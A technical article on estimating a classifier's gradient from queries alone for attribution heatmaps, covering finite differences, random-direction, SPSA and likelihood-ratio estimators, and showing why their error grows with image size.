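# Why gradient estimation variance grows with input dimension, and why this limits sampling-based explanations of large images

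## Explaining an image classifier that can only be queried

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "gazelle". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute these scores using millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular photograph scored high for "gazelle". A common kind of explanation estimates how much each pixel contributed to the score. Someone with access to the network's internals can compute these contributions with calculus in well under a second, but anyone else must alter the image, run the classifier again and see how the score changes. This method works on any classifier, but a large image requires a great many runs, and stopping early gives a noisy explanation that may come out differently the next time. So many runs are needed because the number required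 to estimate a gradient from function values to a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of input values.

### An image as a list of numbers

A pixel in a greyscale image holds one brightness value, and a pixel in a colour image holds three, for red, green and blue. Listing all of an image's values in a row gives a vector whose length is the input dimension, d. For a colour image, d is height times width times three.

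| Image | Calculation | Input dimension d |
|---|---|---|
| 28×28, grey (a scanned handwritten digit) | 28 × 28 | 784 |
| 224×224, colour (a common classifier input) | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |
| 299×299, colour (the Inception v3 network) | 299 × 299 × 3 | 268,203 |
| 1024×1024, colour (about one megapixel) | 1024 × 1024 × 3 | 3,145,728 |

Neighbouring values in a photograph are usually similar, so the photograph in some sense contains less information than its number of values suggests. A method that perturbs every value independently does not benefit from this redundancy.

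### The gradient as an explanation

Let f(x) be the score of one chosen class on the image x. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when the i-th value of x changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If raising the red value of one pixel by 0.01 raises the score from 4.00 to 4.02, the partial derivative for that value is about 2. The gradient, ∇f(x), is the vector of all d partial derivatives, one for each value in the image.

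Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this vector into a heatmap. They started from a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, where the magnitude of the weight wᵢ measures how much input value i matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the partial derivatives. For each pixel, they kept the largest magnitude among its three colour derivatives, which reduces the 150,528 derivatives of a 224×224 image to 50,176 pixel scores.

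Such a heatmap is an attribution map, which scores each pixel or region by how much it contributed to the model's output. The terms "saliency map" and "sensitivity map" mostly mean the same thing. The gradient is only one way to compute the scores. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define an attribution more generally as a vector of d numbers that distributes credit or blame for a prediction among the inputs, and they survey dozens of methods that distribute it differently.

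### What a backward pass gives and what a query gives

Black-box access means submitting inputs to a model and reading its outputs without seeing its weights, internal activations or gradients. Each submission is called a query, or a forward pass. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) likewise distinguishes white-box methods, which require the underlying model, from black-box methods, which use only its interface. A query may return a thousand class scores, but only one of them is being explained, so each query provides one number for the explanation.

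With white-box access, reverse-mode automatic differentiation, which people who work on neural networks call backpropagation, can compute all d partial derivatives of f with less than d times the computation of one evaluation. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) notes that until the 1980s it seemed almost obvious that this would take d times as much.

Backpropagation can compute the gradient of f = x₁x₂x₃ at the point (2, 3, 4) with one forward pass and one backward pass. The forward pass computes and stores a = x₁x₂ = 6, then computes f = a·x₃ = 24. The backward pass starts at the output, where the derivative of f is x₃ = 4 with respect to a and a = 6 with respect to x₃. It then carries the 4 back through the first multiplication, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 for x₁ and 4 × 2 = 8 for x₂. The gradient is (12, 8, 6). The backward pass computes the derivative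 4 once and uses it for both x₁ and x₂, and in a deep network it reuses derivatives this way at every layer. It crosses each link between two operations exactly once, no matter how many inputs there are.

Gasnikov and colleagues state a theorem that if a program evaluates f in T elementary operations, then f and its entire gradient can be computed in at most C·T operations, where the constant C depends neither on the function nor on d. Estimates of C vary a little with what one counts. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts it below 6 and typically at 2 to 3, while the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it often at about 4 to 5. The 2015 survey also timed reverse mode and numerical differences on a function from fluid physics. With 8 variables, reverse mode took 2.2 times as long as evaluating the function itself, and numerical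 differences took 6.9 times as long. With 50 variables, the figures were 2.0 and 28.6. Reverse mode needs more memory, however, because the backward pass uses the intermediate values that the forward pass produced.

The owner of the network can compute all 150,528 derivatives for a 224×224 colour image exactly, using about as much computation as a few forward passes. An outsider who changes one value at a time needs 150,529 queries, one for the original image and one for each change. At a hundred queries a second, that takes 25 minutes, or nearly nine hours for the megapixel image. The difficulty arises because the owner gets d numbers for roughly the same computation that gives the outsider one. Perturbing all the values together at random is an attempt to use fewer queries, but for a fixed number of queries its error grows with d.

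### SmoothGrad and integrated gradients

Even an exact gradient can be a poor explanation. There are two standard remedies, and black-box methods are often designed to imitate them or are evaluated against them.

Gradient maps tend to look speckled, with high scores on pixels that seem to have nothing to do with the object. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They moved from one image to another that a person could not tell apart from it, with the network classifying every image along the way correctly, and plotted the three colour derivatives of a single pixel. The derivatives changed substantially. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random Gaussian noise to the image, computes the gradient of the noisy copy, and averages over n such copies:

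SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × the sum of ∇f(x + εⱼ) for j = 1 to n, with each εⱼ drawn from N(0, σ²).

On photographs, noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked best to the eye, and beyond about 50 copies the maps hardly changed. These settings have lasted: *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses about 50 copies and noise of 5 to 20 per cent. What the average converges to is also clear. Sarpong and Commey show that it is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose score at x is the mean score over noisy copies of x. (This holds if the derivatives keep their signs. Averaging absolute values, as some versions do, gives something that is not the gradient of any smoothed model.)

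SmoothGrad is also a sampling method, but 50 samples are enough for it, while a black-box method may need many thousands. It needs fewer because each sample is a whole gradient vector. On a 224×224 colour image, 50 gradient samples contain about 7.5 million derivatives, compared with 50 numbers from 50 black-box queries.

The other defect is saturation. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2024) illustrates it with a model that has a single input x and outputs the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1. At x = 0 the score is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25. At x = 5 the score is 0.993 and the slope is 0.0066. The score depends only on x, yet the gradient assigns x almost no importance where the score is highest. A confident classifier's score can level off in the same way.

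Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids this by looking at the slope all the way up the curve. The user picks a baseline image x′ that stands for the absence of content, usually a black one, and draws a straight line from it to x. The score for input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line replaces the integral, and each point requires one gradient. The scores of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the sigmoid example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 5, the single input's score is 0.493, which is the full rise from 0.5 to 0.993.

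The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, however the network uses it, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, note that the method therefore fails to highlight the body of a black object. Sarpong and Commey give a simpler example, f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). The baseline (0, 0) gives each input a score of ½, while the baseline (1, 0) gives the first input 0 and the second input 1. Both results are exact, so more queries would make a black-box estimate of either one more accurate but would not show which one a user should want.

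### Why anyone explains a model without its gradients

Backpropagation takes less computation than estimating gradients from queries, so a user who can backpropagate should normally do so, but often this isn't possible. *SMA* (2025), a paper on tracing which inputs shaped the output of language and image-and-text models, notes that in practice these models are often closed services, with no access to parameters or gradients. Owners have a reason beyond general secrecy to withhold gradients. Wang and colleagues cite work by Milli and others showing that an outsider can copy a model far more efficiently from its gradients than from its predictions. For a linear model, the gradient is the weights themselves.

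In other cases there is no useful gradient to withhold. A model built from decision trees splits its inputs at thresholds, so its output changes in steps. Cai and Wunder point out that backpropagation does not work on such a model without adjustments. A system may also pass an image through someone else's software, or take its output from a physical measurement. Gasnikov and colleagues note that backpropagation is then impossible in principle, because there is no chain of known operations to run backwards.

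Black-box explainers are also convenient, because a tool that needs only inputs and outputs works on every model its user has, including future ones. Tokas, Nair and Jackson (2026) present a recent example in *Hide and Seek*. Their method finds images that contain a given concept, locates the concept in each, masks that region and measures how much the model's output changes. Because the method treats the model as a black box, they could apply it to image captioning and satellite image segmentation as well as to classification. LIME, RISE and Shapley sampling, three of the best-known black-box explainers, also hide or replace parts of the input and work from the outputs. The drawback is longer running time, and *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) describes LIME and the Shapley-based SHAP as needing more computation than gradient methods.

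### How to measure the error of an estimate

An estimate made from random perturbations can be wrong because of variance or bias. Suppose the true value of one partial derivative is 2, and four runs of a method return 5, −1, 4 and 0. Their mean is 2, so the method is right on average, but the runs scatter widely, with a variance (mean squared deviation) of 6.5. Averaging 100 independent runs divides the variance by 100 and leaves a typical error of about 0.25. Another method might return 2.4, 2.6, 2.5 and 2.5. These runs scatter little, but their mean is 2.5, so the method has a bias of 0.5, which averaging more runs would not remove.

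Two measures are commonly used to summarize the accuracy of a whole gradient estimate in one number. One is relative error, the expected squared distance between the estimate and the true gradient, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. For example, if the true gradient is (3, 4), its squared length is 25. An estimate of (4, 2) differs from it by (1, −2), a squared distance of 5, which gives a ratio of 5/25 = 0.2. The relative error is the average of this ratio over many random estimates. An estimate of all zeros has a relative error of 1, which is a useful reference point.

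Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the true gradient (3, 4) and the estimate (4, 2), it is 20/(5 × 4.47), or about 0.89. An estimate of (−4, 3) has the right length but a cosine similarity of 0. An estimate of (6, 8) has a relative error of 1, the same as an estimate of all zeros, but its cosine similarity is also 1, and its heatmap would be identical to the true one after the usual rescaling of colours. Cosine similarity is therefore often the more useful measure for an attribution map.

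## How a gradient is estimated from model outputs

To estimate a gradient from queries, one perturbs the image slightly, records the change in the class score, and divides it by the size of the perturbation. Some methods perturb one input value per query, while others perturb all of them at once. The methods also converge to different quantities, which are often not exactly the classifier's gradient.

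### Changing one value at a time

The simplest method comes straight from the definition of a partial derivative. Write eᵢ for the vector that has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, and σ for the step size, the amount by which a perturbation changes each value. The forward difference for input i is

gᵢ = [f(x + σeᵢ) − f(x)] / σ.

All d forward differences share the query f(x), so the whole gradient takes d + 1 queries. The central difference steps in both directions and takes 2d queries:

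gᵢ = [f(x + σeᵢ) − f(x − σeᵢ)] / 2σ.

The forward and central differences both estimate ∂f/∂xᵢ without randomness. Both are exact on a linear function, and the central difference is usually closer on a curved one. For f = x³ at x = 1, where the true slope is 3, a step of 0.1 gives 3.31 with the forward difference and 3.01 with the central one. Shrinking the step to 0.01 makes the forward difference's error about ten times smaller and the central difference's error a hundred times smaller.

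Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, needed gradients of the Inception v3 network but gave up changing one value at a time because it required too many queries. Integrated gradients with 50 points on its line would need 50 times as many queries as a single gradient.

### Changing every value at once

The alternative is to draw a vector u of d independent random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and to add σu to the image. For small σ, the score then changes by about σ times the sum of uⱼ·∂f/∂xⱼ over all the inputs. This one number mixes all d derivatives together. Multiplying it by u separates them again, on average, which gives the two-point forward estimate:

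g = [f(x + σu) − f(x)] / σ × u.

To see why, look at component i. It is approximately

uᵢ² · ∂f/∂xᵢ + the sum of uᵢuⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ over all j other than i.

The numbers in u are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so uᵢ² averages 1 and each product uᵢuⱼ with j ≠ i averages 0. The average over many draws of u is therefore the derivative for input i alone. But in any single draw, the derivatives of the other d − 1 inputs add noise.

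Averaging over n directions takes n + 1 queries, since f(x) is the same for every direction and needs only one query. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), a paper on fooling text-recognition software, uses random directions on full-page document images because the user can choose the number of queries regardless of d. For a given number of queries, however, the error of the estimate still depends on d.

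### An example with three inputs

Take f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1), where the score is 4 and the gradient is (2, −1, 3). Let each component of u be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let σ = 0.1.

Suppose the first draw is u = (1, −1, 1). The perturbed input is (1.1, 0.9, 1.1), and its score is 4.6, an increase of 0.6. Dividing this increase by 0.1 gives 6, and multiplying by u gives the estimate (6, −6, 6). The estimate has the right signs but the wrong sizes. It makes the second and third inputs appear to matter equally, although the third input's derivative is three times as large in magnitude as the second's.

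There are only eight possible draws, and because f is linear, u and −u give the same estimate. That leaves four cases to check.

| Direction u | Change in score divided by σ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 4 | (4, 4, 4) |
| (1, 1, −1) | −2 | (−2, −2, 2) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 6 | (6, −6, 6) |
| (1, −1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

The mean of the four estimates is (2, −1, 3), the exact gradient, but no single estimate is close to it, and one is all zeros. Their average relative error is 2, twice what it would be if every estimate were zero.

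### One-point and mirrored estimates

The one-point estimate leaves out f(x) altogether:

g = f(x + σu) / σ × u.

The one-point estimate takes one query per direction. It has the same mean as the two-point estimate because the two differ by f(x)·u/σ, which averages to zero since u does. For the direction (1, −1, 1) in the example, it gives 4.6/0.1 = 46 times the direction, or (46, −46, 46). Only 6 of that 46 comes from the slope. The other 40 is f(x)/σ, which is unrelated to the gradient and cancels only when averaged over many directions. Reducing σ to 0.01 raises this part to 400. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, note that the variance grows without bound as σ goes to 0, and that people use the two-point form in practice for this reason.

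The mirrored estimate queries the model on both sides of the image:

g = [f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)] / 2σ × u.

The two-point estimate is the average of the one-point estimates for u and −u. In the example, these are (46, −46, 46) and (−34, 34, −34), so their average is (6, −6, 6). Each direction requires two queries.

Spall (1997), in *A One-measurement Form of Simultaneous Stochastic Approximation*, compared the one-query and mirrored forms with a Taylor expansion. Up to higher-order terms,

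f(x + σu)/σ = f(x)/σ + ∇f(x)·u + (σ/2)·uᵀHu,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Only the middle term is useful. In the mirrored form the first and last terms cancel exactly within each pair, whereas in the one-point form they cancel only on average. The two-point forward form removes the first term and leaves the last.

Using one query per direction instead of two can still reduce the total number of queries. On a test problem with five variables, Spall found settings in which the one-query form matched the mirrored form's accuracy with 3,042 queries instead of 4,000. But the function was zero at its minimum, so the f(x)/σ term was small near the solution. From some starting points further away, the one-query form diverged while the mirrored form converged. A classifier's score for its predicted class is seldom near zero, so the one-query form is poorly suited to explanation unless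 one subtracts a constant from the score.

### The likelihood-ratio identity

The one-point estimate can measure a slope without taking a difference between scores because one can differentiate the noise distribution instead of the model.

Let y = x + σu be the noisy image, with u Gaussian. Then y has a normal density p(y; x) centred on x, and the mean score over noisy images is F(x) = ∫ f(y) p(y; x) dy. If x moves slightly, the function f stays where it is and only the density shifts. So

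∇F(x) = ∫ f(y) ∇ₓp(y; x) dy
= ∫ f(y) p(y; x) ∇ₓ log p(y; x) dy
= E[f(y) ∇ₓ log p(y; x)].

The second line uses the rule that the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p. The last line averages quantities that an outsider can compute, each of which is a score from a query multiplied by the gradient of a log-density that the user chose. This result is the likelihood-ratio identity. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) derives it in the same steps and also calls the resulting method the score-function estimator and REINFORCE. (In "score-function", "score" is the statistical term for ∇ log p, not a class score.) The derivation requires a smooth density but not a smooth model, so the method also works on decision trees.

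For Gaussian noise, log p(y; x) is −‖y − x‖²/2σ² plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to x is (y − x)/σ², which is u/σ. Substituting this gives

∇F(x) = E[f(x + σu) u] / σ,

and the expression inside the average is the one-point estimate.

The identity also shows why subtracting any constant β from the score f(y) leaves the mean of the estimate unchanged. The density integrates to 1 wherever its centre is, so the average of ∇ₓ log p is zero. Choosing β = f(x) turns the one-point estimate into the two-point forward one. The 2019 survey recommends always subtracting such a constant, because the variance is high without one. High variance is still the standard criticism of the method, including in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026).

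Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) applied the likelihood-ratio method to image explanations in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*. They add noise to n copies of the image, query the model on each, multiply the model's score by the negative gradient of the noise's log-density, and average the products. For Gaussian noise, this is again the one-point estimate. They then use the result in place of the gradient in existing explainers such as integrated gradients.

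### The estimates converge to the gradient of a smoothed model

The identity gives the gradient of the smoothed model F, which SmoothGrad also converges to. Zhang and colleagues prove that the mean of their estimate equals the average of ∇f over noisy copies of the image. Someone with black-box access, Gaussian noise and unlimited queries would therefore get a SmoothGrad map, which may be what they want. If they want the plain gradient ∇f, the difference between ∇F and ∇f is a bias.

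The size of the gap between the smoothed and original gradients depends on the function. Smoothing leaves a linear function unchanged and adds only a constant to a quadratic, so neither gradient changes. For f = x³, the smoothed function is x³ + 3σ²x, and its slope at x = 1 with σ = 0.1 is 3.03 instead of 3. This bias is proportional to σ². The two-point and mirrored estimates have the same mean as the one-point estimate, and therefore the same bias.

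In *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Ma and Huang (2025) show how to avoid the bias. Their method uses a sequence of ever smaller steps σ₁, σ₂, σ₃, … The exact slope along u equals the forward difference at σ₁ plus an infinite series of corrections, each of which accounts for replacing one step with the next. The method picks one correction at random and divides it by the probability of picking it, which gives the right total on average. Each estimate needs only four queries, and its mean is the gradient of f itself. Ma and Huang also give a one-query version, but its variance can be infinite. Even the good versions only match the variance of the ordinary two-point estimate, so for a large image they remove the bias but leave the variance, which is the larger problem. They also assume exact outputs, since very small steps magnify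 any noise.

### Directions from a sphere, and random signs

Some methods draw u uniformly from the unit sphere, so that it always has length 1. Its d squared components then add up to 1, and each averages 1/d instead of 1. A factor of d makes up for this:

g = d × [f(x + δu) − f(x)] / δ × u.

Here δ is the length of the whole perturbation. Each value typically changes by δ/√d, which corresponds to σ in the other formulas. On a 224×224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, δ = 1 typically changes each value by 0.0026, less than the 1/255 gap between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

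Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2008), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, prove that the one-point version of this estimate has a mean of exactly ∇f̂(x), where f̂ is f averaged over the solid ball of radius δ around each point. In one dimension, this follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The ball is the interval from x − δ to x + δ, and the derivative of the average of f over it is [f(x + δ) − f(x − δ)]/(2δ). The sphere consists of the two endpoints, and averaging the one-point estimate over them gives the same expression. The proof does not require f to be differentiable.

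In *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019) use the two-point sphere estimate to explain models that can only be queried, such as one that rejects loan applications. They use the estimated gradient to search for the smallest change to an application that would alter the decision. Tu and colleagues point out that other work omits the factor of d. This shrinks every component by the same factor, so the heatmap is unchanged.

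Random signs, as in the three-input example, come from a method called SPSA, for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, which Spall (1992), in *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation*, introduced for minimising functions from noisy measurements. Its formula divides by uᵢ where the others multiply:

gᵢ = [f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)] / (2σuᵢ).

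When uᵢ is +1 or −1, dividing by uᵢ is the same as multiplying by it, so the result is the mirrored estimate. For other distributions, the difference matters a great deal. Gaussian and uniform draws can fall arbitrarily close to zero, and the average of 1/|uᵢ| is infinite, so Spall's conditions exclude both. SPSA also smooths the model, but a little differently for each input. The mean of component i is the derivative of f with respect to input i, averaged over random signs for the other inputs and over the whole interval from −σ to σ for input i.

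| Method | Queries | Mean of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forward differences, one value at a time | d + 1 | ∇f, with an error that shrinks with σ |
| Central differences, one value at a time | 2d | ∇f, with an error that shrinks with σ² |
| One-point, n Gaussian directions | n | Gradient of f averaged over Gaussian noise |
| Two-point forward, n Gaussian directions | n + 1 | Same |
| Mirrored, n Gaussian directions | 2n | Same |
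| Two-point forward, n sphere directions | n + 1 | Gradient of f averaged over a ball |
| SPSA, n vectors of random signs | 2n | Derivatives of f, each averaged slightly differently |

### Choosing the step size

If outputs were exact, a smaller step would always reduce the bias. But a service may round its scores to a few decimal places, and a network's arithmetic also has limited precision. If each output can be wrong by up to ε, the difference between two outputs can be wrong by up to 2ε, and dividing by a small σ magnifies that error.

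Berahas and colleagues bound the distance between the forward-difference estimate and the true gradient by

√d·Lσ/2 + 2√d·ε/σ.

The constant L limits how fast the gradient changes, so the gradients at two images a distance r apart differ by at most Lr. The first term is the error from curvature. The derivative changes by at most Lσ over a step of length σ, which causes an error of at most Lσ/2 in the forward difference. The second term is the magnified output error. Both terms contain √d because the length of a vector of d equal-sized errors is √d times the size of each error.

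The first term grows with σ and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at

σ = 2√(ε/L),

and the bound there is 2√(dLε). The argument covers errors of any kind as long as they stay below ε, so it applies to rounding. For central differences the bound is √d·Mσ²/6 + √d·ε/σ, where M limits how fast the second derivatives change, and the best step is the cube root of 3ε/M. (A summary table in the paper has 6 in place of 3, but 3 is what minimises the bound.)

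For example, if L = 2 and a service reports scores to four decimal places, then ε = 0.00005, the best step is 0.01, and each derivative may be wrong by up to 0.02. If the service reports whole percentages, ε is 0.005, the best step is 0.1, and the possible error is 0.2. Making the output a hundred times more precise therefore makes the derivatives only ten times more accurate. In practice, the user doesn't know L and has to guess it or try several step sizes. The step also can't be smaller than 1/255 if the service accepts only ordinary 8-bit image files.

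Many image classifiers also have kinks because they use the ReLU function, max(0, t), whose slope is 0 for negative t and 1 for positive t. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the boundaries. No finite L holds across such a jump, so the bound does not apply directly to these networks. Berahas and colleagues mention one workaround, which is to treat the network as a smooth function plus a bounded error and include that error in ε.

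A single ReLU at t = 0.01, where the slope is 1, shows the effect of a kink. A central difference with a step of 0.005 stays on one side of the kink and gives the exact slope. With a step of 0.1, it gives (0.11 − 0)/0.2 = 0.55, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 gives 0.54 on average. Both values reasonably summarize how the function behaves within about 0.1 of the point, but neither equals the derivative there.

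### Why not change one pixel at a time?

When outputs are exact and there are enough queries to cover all d values, changing one value at a time is better than using random directions. It gives nearly the exact gradient, and Berahas and colleagues conclude that random directions need at least as many queries to match it. Random directions can be the better choice only when there are fewer queries or the outputs are imprecise.

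After 1,000 queries, a one-at-a-time scan of a 224×224 colour image has covered fewer than 1 per cent of the values and provides no information about the rest. Random directions give a very noisy estimate for every value from the first query.

Rounding can make the one-at-a-time scan's estimates wrong even when the scan finishes. Suppose every derivative is 0.001 or −0.001 and the service reports scores to four decimals. A step of 0.01 on a single value changes the score by 0.00001, a tenth of the last reported digit. Usually the reported score stays the same and the estimated derivative is 0. Occasionally the change crosses a rounding boundary, so the reported score changes by 0.0001 and the estimate is 0.01 or −0.01, ten times too large.

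If all 150,528 values change by 0.01 with random signs, their contributions to the score partly cancel. A sum of d terms of equal size and random sign is typically √d times as large as one term. The square root of 150,528 is about 388, so the score moves by about 0.0039, or 39 units of the last digit. When the derivatives differ, perturbing every value still moves the output about √d times as far as perturbing one value by the same amount, if the changes are compared by their root mean square.

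The perturbation that produces this larger signal also moves the image √d times as far from the original, 3.9 instead of 0.01 in the example, so it is more likely to cross kinks and reach regions where the gradient is different. The 0.0039 is the combined effect of all the values, and a single query cannot separate their individual effects.

Separating the effects of individual variables matters less when the goal is to minimise a function. In *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, Spall (1998) describes a simulation in which a neural network with 412 weights was tuned to control a wastewater plant. Over 80 steps, SPSA, which changes all the weights at once, used 160 measurements, while one-at-a-time differences used 65,920, yet the two had similar accuracy after the first few steps. Spall says that one random change to all the variables is as informative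 as a full set of single changes "for optimization". A search can tolerate a step in a poor direction because errors in later steps tend to cancel it. An attribution map describes the gradient at one image, so the errors have to be averaged out by repeating the estimate at that image, which uses up the queries that SPSA saves at each step of a search.

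## Why the error grows in proportion to the number of inputs

Averaging over many random directions separates the effects of the d input values. For a linear function, we can calculate exactly how many directions this takes. A classifier is nearly linear over a small step, and any curvature adds to the error, so the linear case shows roughly the best accuracy that this averaging can give.

### The variance of one estimated derivative

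Let f be a linear function with gradient a = (a₁, …, a_d), and write |a|² for its squared length, the sum of all the aⱼ². On a linear function the step size σ cancels, so the two-point estimate from one Gaussian direction u is g = (a·u)u, where a·u is the sum of all the products aᵢuᵢ. The estimate for input j is

gⱼ = aⱼuⱼ² + uⱼ × (the sum of aᵢuᵢ over all i other than j).

The two terms average aⱼ and zero, as before, but both vary from draw to draw:

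- For a Gaussian uⱼ, the square uⱼ² has mean 1 and variance 2, so the first term has variance 2aⱼ².
- The sum in the second term has variance |a|² − aⱼ². Multiplying it by uⱼ, which is independent of it and has mean 0 and variance 1, leaves that variance unchanged.
- The two terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to |a|² + aⱼ².

Averaging over n independent directions divides the variance by n:

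variance of gⱼ = (|a|² + aⱼ²)/n.

Adding this up over all d inputs gives (d|a|² + |a|²)/n. Dividing by |a|² gives the relative error:

relative error = (d + 1)/n.

Berahas and colleagues derive the same expression. To keep the relative error fixed, n has to grow in proportion to d.

With random signs, uⱼ² is always 1, so the first term does not vary. The variance for input j is then (|a|² − aⱼ²)/n, and the relative error is (d − 1)/n. In the earlier example of three inputs, the gradient was (2, −1, 3), so |a|² is 14 and the variances for a single direction are 10, 13 and 5. They add up to 28, which is twice |a|² and matches the relative error of 2 in that example. Directions from a sphere also give a relative error of (d − 1)/n.

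*An Educated Guess* (Hübotter, Thill et al., 2026) gives a formula for the relative error when the direction's components are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is (d + μ₄ − 2)/n, where μ₄, the average of uⱼ⁴, is 3 for Gaussian components, 1.8 for uniform ones and 1 for random signs. Random signs have the smallest error, because μ₄ cannot be less than 1 when the variance is 1. For an image, though, d is so large that the difference between d + 1 for Gaussian components and d − 1 for random signs is negligible.

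### Noise from all the other inputs

Almost all the noise in gⱼ comes from inputs other than j, because |a|² is a sum over all d inputs and aⱼ² is only one term. The derivative estimates for all inputs therefore have about the same noise, with a standard deviation of about |a|/√n, whether the true derivative is large or zero.

If all the derivatives have the same magnitude, that magnitude is |a|/√d, and the signal-to-noise ratio is √(n/d). For a 224×224 colour image and 5,000 directions, this ratio is 0.18. The estimate of a derivative of 1 then has a standard deviation of 5.5 and the right sign only 57 per cent of the time.

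Enlarging an image lowers the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose we double a photograph's width and height, and the classifier first averages each block of four new pixels back into one. The scores don't change, but the derivative for each new pixel is a quarter of the old one. There are four times as many pixels, so |a|² is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4 of what it was, and the noise falls by half. Because the signal falls to a quarter, the ratio halves, and restoring it takes four times as many directions.

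The relative error does not depend on how the gradient is distributed over the inputs. If the score depends on only 100 of the 150,528 values, the estimates for the other 150,428 are just as noisy. But an uneven gradient makes the strongest values easier to find. Among 150,528 noisy estimates, the largest error is typically about 4.6 standard deviations. With 5,000 directions, a single value has to account for about 0.4 per cent of |a|² to match that error, which is more than 600 times the average share.

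### Cosine similarity for images of different sizes

Cosine similarity, the more useful measure for a heatmap, follows from two averages. The dot product of the estimate with a averages |a|². The squared length of the estimate averages |a|² plus the squared error, which is |a|² × (n + d + 1)/n. When n is large, neither quantity varies much around its average, so

cosine similarity ≈ √(n/(n + d + 1)).

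(For Gaussian directions the exact mean of the squared cosine is n/(n + d − 1), which for an image is practically the same.)

| Image | Input dimension d | Relative error, n = 5,000 | Cosine similarity, n = 5,000 | Directions needed for a cosine of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28, grey | 784 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 3,300 |
| 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 30 | 0.18 | 642,000 |
| 299×299, colour | 268,203 | 54 | 0.14 | 1.14 million |
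| 1024×1024, colour | 3,145,728 | 629 | 0.04 | 13.4 million |

With 5,000 directions, the map of a handwritten digit is close to the true gradient, while the map of an ordinary photograph is mostly noise. Reaching a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true gradient takes about 4.3d directions, where d is the number of inputs. At a hundred queries a second, this takes an hour and 47 minutes for the 224×224 image and 37 hours for the megapixel one.

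Most of the relative error of 30 comes from the estimate's scale. Multiplying the whole estimate by n/(n + d + 1), about 0.03 here, reduces the relative error to 0.97 and leaves the heatmap unchanged. An estimate of all zeros would have a relative error of 1. The estimate does contain some information, because it is more similar to the true gradient than an unrelated random vector would be. Two unrelated random vectors of this length typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.003 in magnitude.

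### Curvature and the one-point estimate

A real classifier's score is curved, which adds variance. Ma and Huang bound the variance of their four-query estimator for directions from a sphere. The first term of the bound is (d − 1)|∇f|², the same as in the linear case. The remaining terms are of order L²d³σ², where L again limits how fast the gradient changes. The factor d³ describes the worst case, in which the score curves as sharply as L allows in every direction at once. These terms shrink with the step size σ and stay below the first term if σ is well below |∇f|/(Ld). With exact outputs, a user can make the curvature terms as small as desired by reducing σ, but the first term does not depend on σ.

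The one-point estimate, which does not subtract f(x), has a further term. On a linear function it equals

(f(x)/σ)u + (a·u)u.

The first part adds f(x)²/σ² to the variance of every input, or d·f(x)²/σ² in total for each direction. The relative error becomes

[d + 1 + d·f(x)²/(σ²|a|²)]/n.

A perturbation typically changes the score by σ|a|. If the score is 10 and the typical change is 0.5, the score is 20 times the change, and the square of 20 is 400. The one-point estimate then needs about 401 times as many directions as the two-point estimate for the same accuracy.

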